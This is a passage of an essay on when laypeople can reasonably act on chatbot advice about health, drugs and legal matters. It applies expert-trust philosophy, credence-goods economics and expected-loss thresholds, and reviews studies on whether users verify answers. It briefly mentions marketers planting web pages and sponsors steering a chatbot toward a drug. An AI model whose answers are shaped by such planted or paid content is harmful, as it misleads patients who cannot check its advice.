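In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady objects that dependent opinions are not generally worthless and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman's arithmetic holds whenever R₂ is exactly 1, so much depends on how often that happens. A follower who chose a guru over many others for good reasons may give a layperson some evidence that the guru is reliable. This doesn't apply to two models that learned the same misconception from the same old articles, because neither model chose those articles for good reasons.

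Third parties appraise human experts through degrees, licences and references. These can mislead too, and Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found many credentials in the mental health profession but doubtful expertise. A chatbot's nearest equivalents are exam scores and leaderboard positions. A doctor's exam result still describes the same person a year later, but a provider can replace a model overnight, so a published score may describe an earlier model. Doctors also learn in training how to question patients, which a model can do badly and still pass a written exam. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the models scored highly on written cases, but the people who used them did not do as well.

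A human expert's interests are often the easiest thing to find out about them. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows the sponsor can discount the praise. A chatbot user can find out that the provider sells adverts or subscriptions, but not whether this affected the answer about drug A. Another philosopher, Alexander Guerrero, asks what a layperson should do if all the experts may be biased, or if nobody knows which ones are. He suspects that we are usually in this situation, and someone choosing between chatbots from large companies certainly is.

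Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. A patient can likewise check whether a rash faded in three days, as the chatbot predicted. Emergencies are too rare for this to work. To be 95% confident that "it can wait" is wrong less than 0.5% of the time, someone would need about 600 such answers with known outcomes, none of them wrong. No user has that many, and the provider would have changed the model long before anyone could collect them.

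*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic than Goldman and questions whether this approach reliably leads a layperson to a better justified judgment. But someone deciding whether to go to the hospital can make that choice without first settling whom to believe, so this problem would matter less to them than it seems.

### Magnus's case against believing a chatbot

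In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) asked whether anyone should believe a chatbot's claims without confirming them elsewhere, even to the modest extent that shoppers believe a website that lists a product as out of stock. He examined five methods that people use to judge claims online and argued that chatbots frustrate all of them.

Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be an authority because it models language and not the world. He imagines a language model trained on chess games, commentary and gossip among players. It might play well for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. In a partial counterexample, researchers trained a model only on records of Othello games and found good evidence that it had formed an internal picture of the board. Magnus answers that a chatbot's training text also includes debates about the game's history and essays on Shakespeare's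 play, and any of these might affect its next move.

Style is no better as a guide. People who write like physicists have usually learned some physics, but a model can learn the style alone. Judging whether a claim is plausible can only help you reject it. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a term from his own field, it once replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone can see from the name that this is wrong. A plausible answer proves little, because a chatbot doesn't separate its guesses from its assertions as a careful person would.

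Readers also test a source on what they already know before trusting it on what they don't. This is reasonable with a human expert, whose knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's does. But ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument correctly and then get the related thesis wrong, so this test would have misled its user. The last method is to compare several sources. Magnus asks why anyone would consult the chatbot at all if those sources include reliable traditional ones.

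He admits that other methods or combinations of methods might work, and that his survey doesn't prove that chatbots can't be trusted. He ends with a rule adapted from the sociologist Harry Collins, that nobody should trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly.

A measured error rate can be a reason to act on a chatbot's advice. Error rates vary with the model, the topic and the wording, so Magnus is right that a single figure for a chatbot makes no sense. But the accuracy of a blood test also varies with the illness and the patient, and doctors measure it separately for each use. If a recent study found that a particular model correctly identified nearly all urological emergencies, a man with those symptoms has a clear reason to take its advice to seek care tonight seriously, whether or not the model has any notion of truth. The chess argument helps explain why errors occur,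 but it can't show how common they are. Magnus's example also comes from ChatGPT 3.5, which many later systems outperform.

A chatbot can also help people compare sources by suggesting which one to consult. ChatGPT's warning about the woman in Indonesia was useful mainly because it gave the family a reason to measure her blood pressure, and they could trust the reading without trusting the chatbot.

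This reply gives more reason to trust a chatbot's alarming advice than its reassuring advice. A study of written cases can show that a model usually recognises an emergency, but it can rarely show that the model's reassurance is wrong in fewer than one in 200 cases when people describe their own symptoms. The reply therefore leaves much of Magnus's scepticism unanswered when the advice is "it can wait".

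### What keeps experts honest when buyers can't judge

People bought advice they couldn't check from doctors and mechanics long before chatbots existed. Economists classify products partly by when the buyer can judge them. Buyers can judge a shirt before paying for it and a restaurant meal after eating it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a third category, credence goods, which buyers may be unable to judge even after using them.

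Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, explain that the buyer of a credence good doesn't know what they need. A driver whose car runs again can't tell whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment. The seller can do too little, do too much, or charge for work they didn't do. In a Swiss study they cite, the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. The two groups may differ in other ways, but we would expect this difference if surgeons operated more readily on patients who couldn't judge whether they needed surgery.

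A chatbot that wrongly says "it can wait" is recommending too little. Unlike the mechanic, the provider of a general chatbot usually earns nothing from the extra treatment the chatbot recommends. But if a clinic or the maker of drug A pays the provider, the provider has an incentive to have the chatbot recommend too much.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe three safeguards. Liability makes the seller answer for treatment that fails to solve the problem. Verifiability lets the buyer check what the seller did, as when a driver asks the mechanic for the replaced part. Separating advice from sale removes the adviser's profit from unnecessary treatment, which is why doctors and pharmacies are often separate businesses. In their model, either liability or verifiability is enough to keep sellers honest, as long as customers are alike and it is much cheaper for one expert to do both the diagnosis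 and the repair.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009) tested this theory in an experiment with 936 participants. Liability was crucial, while verifiability had only a minor effect. Letting sellers build a reputation made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient. This suggests that competition between chatbot companies may not be enough to protect patients, although an experimental market leaves out many of the pressures on a real company, such as press coverage.

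Courts have begun to assign liability for chatbots' mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a 2024 Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline argued that the chatbot on its website was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on the site. The case concerned a company's own chatbot, so it doesn't settle who is responsible when a general chatbot compares two drugs badly.

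Several courts have penalised lawyers for filing papers that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Professionals who pass on a chatbot's mistake may therefore have to answer for it, which gives them a reason to check. A patient who takes a chatbot's comparison of drug A with another drug to a pharmacist gains some protection from this. The pharmacist also has an interest in selling drugs, but one who stocks both has less reason to favour drug A than its maker has.

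### What provider documents and outside tests add

Before relying on a chatbot, users can read what its provider publishes, including system cards and sometimes the rules the company wants its models to follow. Admitted faults in these documents deserve more weight than praise, because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 disclosed hidden limits that users could hardly have found by asking questions.

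If a card mentions no such limits, that is much weaker evidence that none exist. Published rules describe what a company wants, so a rule that the model should send people with stroke symptoms to hospital doesn't show how often it does so. But a public promise gives regulators something to enforce. Blanchard and colleagues mention the American company DoNotPay, which had to pay $193,000 after marketing its chatbot, without evidence, as the equivalent of a human lawyer.

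Independent testers can ask thousands of questions and have less reason to flatter the product. A test is most useful if it is recent, names the model in the user's app and covers the same kind of problem. Even then, the firm behind the app may have added its own instructions, and the patient may describe the symptoms less clearly than the testers did. A test from last month also won't reflect a page about drug A that a marketer planted last week.

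Few people with chest pain will stop to read a 319-page document. These sources help most when people read them in advance, or when a journalist or doctor has read them and told people which questions a chatbot handles badly.

### The action threshold

The action threshold is the highest probability of error at which following the advice is still the better choice. For the advice "it can wait", the threshold depends on the losses from a hospital visit and from a missed emergency. This example assumes a loss of 1 for the visit, which covers the lost night, the fare and perhaps a bill, and a loss of 200 for the missed emergency. It also assumes that going to hospital in time would avoid the whole loss of 200.

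If p is the chance that "it can wait" is wrong, waiting costs 200 × p on average. Going costs 1 whether or not there is an emergency. Waiting is therefore the better choice only if

200 × p < 1, or p < 1 ÷ 200 = 0.5%

In the earlier example of two models with linked errors, the answer they agreed on had a 3.4% chance of being wrong. If 1,000 people faced that risk and all waited, 34 would miss an emergency. Counting a hospital visit as 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency as 200, the total harm would be 6,800 if they all waited and 1,000 if they all went to hospital. Two chatbots agreeing that "it can wait" is therefore not enough to justify waiting here, though it would be if a missed emergency were less than about 29 times as bad as a visit.

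| Cost of the mistake, in visits | Action threshold | Is a 3.4% risk low enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | Yes |
| 29 | About 3.4% | Borderline |
| 200 | 0.5% | No |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | No |

Many people would consider an untreated stroke much worse than 200 lost evenings, which makes the threshold stricter. For a sprained ankle that might need an X-ray, 10 evenings may be too many. The exact number often doesn't matter, because the risk stays clearly on the same side of the threshold across a wide range of numbers.

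The person doesn't need to know why the answer might be wrong. If there is a 0.3% chance of a dangerous honest error, a 0.15% chance that structural influence hides the danger and a 0.1% chance that manipulation hides it, the total is 0.55% and the person should go. Identifying the cause helps only if it suggests a way to reduce the total.

The same costs make "go tonight" much easier to follow. Going is worthwhile whenever the chance of an emergency is above 0.5%, so the advice can be a false alarm 99 times out of 100 and still be right to follow. Someone can go to hospital on a chatbot's advice while believing, correctly, that they are probably fine. (A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would add no information, and the person would have to go by the prior alone.)

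Calling an advice line can be better than either waiting or going in. Suppose there is still a 1% chance of an emergency after the chatbot has said "it can wait", and that a visit counts as a loss of 1, a call as 0.1 and a missed emergency as 200. For 1,000 people, the total loss is 2,000 if they all wait and 1,000 if they all go in. If they all call first, and the nurse sends in nine of the ten people with an emergency and a fifth of the others, the total is 507, made up of 100 for the calls, 207 for the visits and 200 for the one missed emergency. Someone with an obvious warning sign, such as crushing chest pain, should call an ambulance and skip these calculations.

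### Choosing between two acceptable drugs

The choice between two drugs has a much higher threshold because both are acceptable. If taking drug A when drug B would suit better is as bad as the reverse mistake, the threshold is 50%. The patient can then follow a recommendation for drug A if it is more likely than not the better choice, so even a chatbot that is wrong 40% of the time is somewhat useful.

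The patient can often also correct a mistake. If drug A makes them drowsy, they can tell the doctor after two weeks and ask to switch, so the wrong choice may mean two bad weeks instead of a year. Being able to switch also limits the harm from a hidden sponsor, since the sponsor would have steered the patient to a drug the doctor considered suitable. But if drug A costs $40 more a month, the loss continues until somebody notices, so the patient should ask about the price.

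Some parts of the decision are harder to reverse. Some drugs are unsafe to stop suddenly, others interact dangerously with something the patient already takes, and falling asleep at the wheel on the first morning could be fatal. Here the patient should use the stricter reasoning of the hospital decision and ask the pharmacist before taking the first tablet. Asking may take five minutes, so it is worth doing even if a serious problem is unlikely.

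### Rules that hold whatever the cause

Three rules follow from these calculations, and a user can apply them without knowing whether an answer is mistaken, restricted or paid for. One is to prefer steps that can be reversed. Someone with savings could move a small sum first and leave the five-year contract unsigned until an adviser has read it. A tenant whose only source for a legal claim is a chatbot can ask the landlord for an itemised list of deductions without accepting any of them.

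Advice to do nothing about a possible emergency needs stronger support than advice to seek help. The same applies outside medicine. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that a letter's deadline isn't binding, the tenant could lose the whole deposit, while replying on time costs only the price of a stamp. The rule has exceptions, because seeking help can also do harm. For example, advice to take an extra dose while waiting for a doctor is a treatment recommendation and needs checking too.

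Finally, the user can turn the chatbot's answer into questions for someone who is accountable for their reply. The patient might ask the pharmacist, "I drive to work at seven. Which of these is more likely to make me drowsy, and does either clash with my other tablets?" It is better to ask before mentioning the chatbot's recommendation. A pharmacist who hears it first may just go along with it, which would make their agreement weaker evidence, as with a follower who agrees with the guru.

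### How people check, and whether warnings help

These rules assume that users check what matters, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent users, and 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it. Asked what they always verify, 68% chose facts and 52% chose numbers. Most respondents were young students, largely in technical subjects, and people may report better habits than they have.

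Records of real conversations show less checking. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies in two large collections of conversations. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 replies to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. The records don't show whether anyone opened a leaflet or phoned a doctor, so this figure doesn't contradict Pyae's. The users had also chosen to share their conversations, so they may not be typical.

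Biswas and Lin also found appeals to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers, but written-out web addresses in only 1.33%. The real gap is probably smaller, because their own check suggests that about a third of the apparent appeals were false matches, and the records omitted some links that users would have seen. A patient cannot find a source from the phrase "studies show" alone, so the phrase is no reason to trust an answer more.

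Companies mostly respond to the risk of error with general warnings, such as the note under the chat box that the chatbot can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the research on such measures and found weak and mixed effects. In a randomised trial with medical students, the standard ChatGPT warning had no detectable effect on whether they took the chatbot's diagnostic advice. In another study, discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general, but didn't significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims.

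In Pyae's survey, trust and checking were almost uncorrelated (0.01). The survey had only one question about each, so it can't rule out a small effect, but the result fits the trial. Both suggest that lowering people's trust may not make them check more.

Measures that make checking easier or point to a particular weakness look more promising. In the research that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people relied less on wrong answers when they came with sources or contained visible inconsistencies. Explanations alone made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. Telling people where an AI system tends to fail helped them catch its errors in three kinds of task. But none of the studies compared high-risk with low-risk topics, so they don't show whether people are more careful when a question is about their health.

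A user can apply the same idea by deciding in advance what to always check, such as doses, deadlines, sums of money and any advice to wait. This seems easier to stick to than a general resolution to be careful, though no study has tested this habit.

### What too much distrust costs

A warning can also make people too distrustful. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 400-person experiment in which a disclaimer and two other measures reduced reliance on wrong advice in some conditions but mostly did not help participants tell good advice from bad. Someone who distrusts every answer equally will also ignore correct advice to "go tonight".

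How much a person loses by distrusting a chatbot depends on what they do instead. The imaginary chatbot from the start of this section wrongly reassured 10% of people with an emergency and sent 30% of the others to hospital unnecessarily. The table gives the total loss for 1,000 people, again counting a visit as 1 and a missed emergency as 200.

| What everyone does | If 2% have an emergency | If 10% have an emergency |
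|---|---|---|
| Goes to hospital | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Follows the chatbot | 712 | 2,360 |
| Stays at home | 4,000 | 20,000 |

People who can easily get to a hospital should ignore this chatbot's reassurance if their symptoms carry a 10% risk. But for people who would otherwise stay at home, following the chatbot's advice is far better at either level of risk. Telling them not to trust it, without offering an alternative, could do a lot of harm.

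The threshold also depends on what a person can afford. If a hospital bill makes the visit ten times as burdensome for someone without insurance, and the harm of a missed emergency stays at 200, their threshold rises from 0.5% to 5%. They would then be justified in waiting at a 3.4% risk of error. They value their life as much as a richer neighbour does, but the bill might leave them unable to pay rent. A free advice line would help them more than a stronger warning under the chat box, because it would give them someone to call.

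Distrust of experts does similar harm. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that people who have paid too much in the past may put off car repairs and medical check-ups. A patient who has made several needless visits on a chatbot's advice might likewise stay at home the next time it advises going that night.
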